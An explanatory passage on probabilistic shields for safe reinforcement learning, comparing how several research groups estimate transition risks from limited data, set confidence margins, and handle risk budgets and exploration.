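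Suppose a step on the ridge led to a slip in 30 of 1,000 samples. A shield that relied on the 3 per cent estimate would allow too much risk if the true probability were 4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this single transition runs from about 2 to 4.3 per cent, and the new shield uses the upper end. In the experiments, shields based on simple estimates often missed the required level of safety when samples were scarce. The interval-based shields met it, but the researchers sometimes had too few samples to construct one. The proof is stronger evidence than these tests, which measured safety over only 15 episodes at a time.

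The simulator can place the agent in any state, so this method leaves no state in the model unvisited, but it can still miss a rare event. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that even many samples can't prove that a transition is impossible. The designer must either know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for each. If the designer assumes at least 1 per cent and the gust has a probability of 0.01 per cent, the shield may leave the gust out.

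Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, work from a fixed set of old records, without a simulator. The designer has to supply the unsafe states and a map of which transitions are possible. Around each estimated probability, the software adds a margin of

√( log(2/δ) / 2N )

Here N is the number of times the action appears in that state, and δ is the accepted chance of error for one transition. With δ = 0.001, the margin is 0.06 after 1,000 records and 0.62 after 10. The interval for a rarely tried action therefore covers most of the range from 0 to 1, and the shield evaluates the action by its worst case.

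If the data contain nothing about a state, every action there with an uncertain outcome may look unsafe. The theorem assumes that some action always passes the safety check. When none does, the program allows the actions with the best worst case, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. At the second edge, the designer's map may provide information that the records lack. If it shows that only a step to the right can lead to a fall, the shield blocks that step.

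In the experiments of Galesloot and colleagues, the shield guarantees with 90 per cent confidence that after each permitted action, the agent can still keep the risk of a violation below a threshold, which was 20 per cent in three of the four tasks. The shield does not count risks that the agent has already taken, so an agent that took a 20 per cent risk three times in a row would have a 49 per cent chance of a violation. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prevents this by giving the agent a risk budget for the whole run.

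Brorholt and colleagues update their shield while the agent learns. Early on, the shield can't distinguish dangerous actions from untried ones, so it may block large safe areas and prevent the agent from collecting the data needed to unblock them. The researchers therefore let the agent bypass the shield in 5 per cent of its steps and choose any action at random. As a result, training is no longer fully protected.

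Only one of their ways of estimating the probabilities has a guarantee for a limited amount of data, and it sometimes needed more data than the agent collected. Their standard version, which has no such guarantee, reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 40 per cent to zero on the two roads and from 99 to 4 per cent at the gravity well. In a task where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, 8 per cent of episodes were still unsafe, although the shield's threshold was 5 per cent. The agent had settled on the first route that seemed fairly safe, and the shield then kept it there because less explored routes looked more dangerous.
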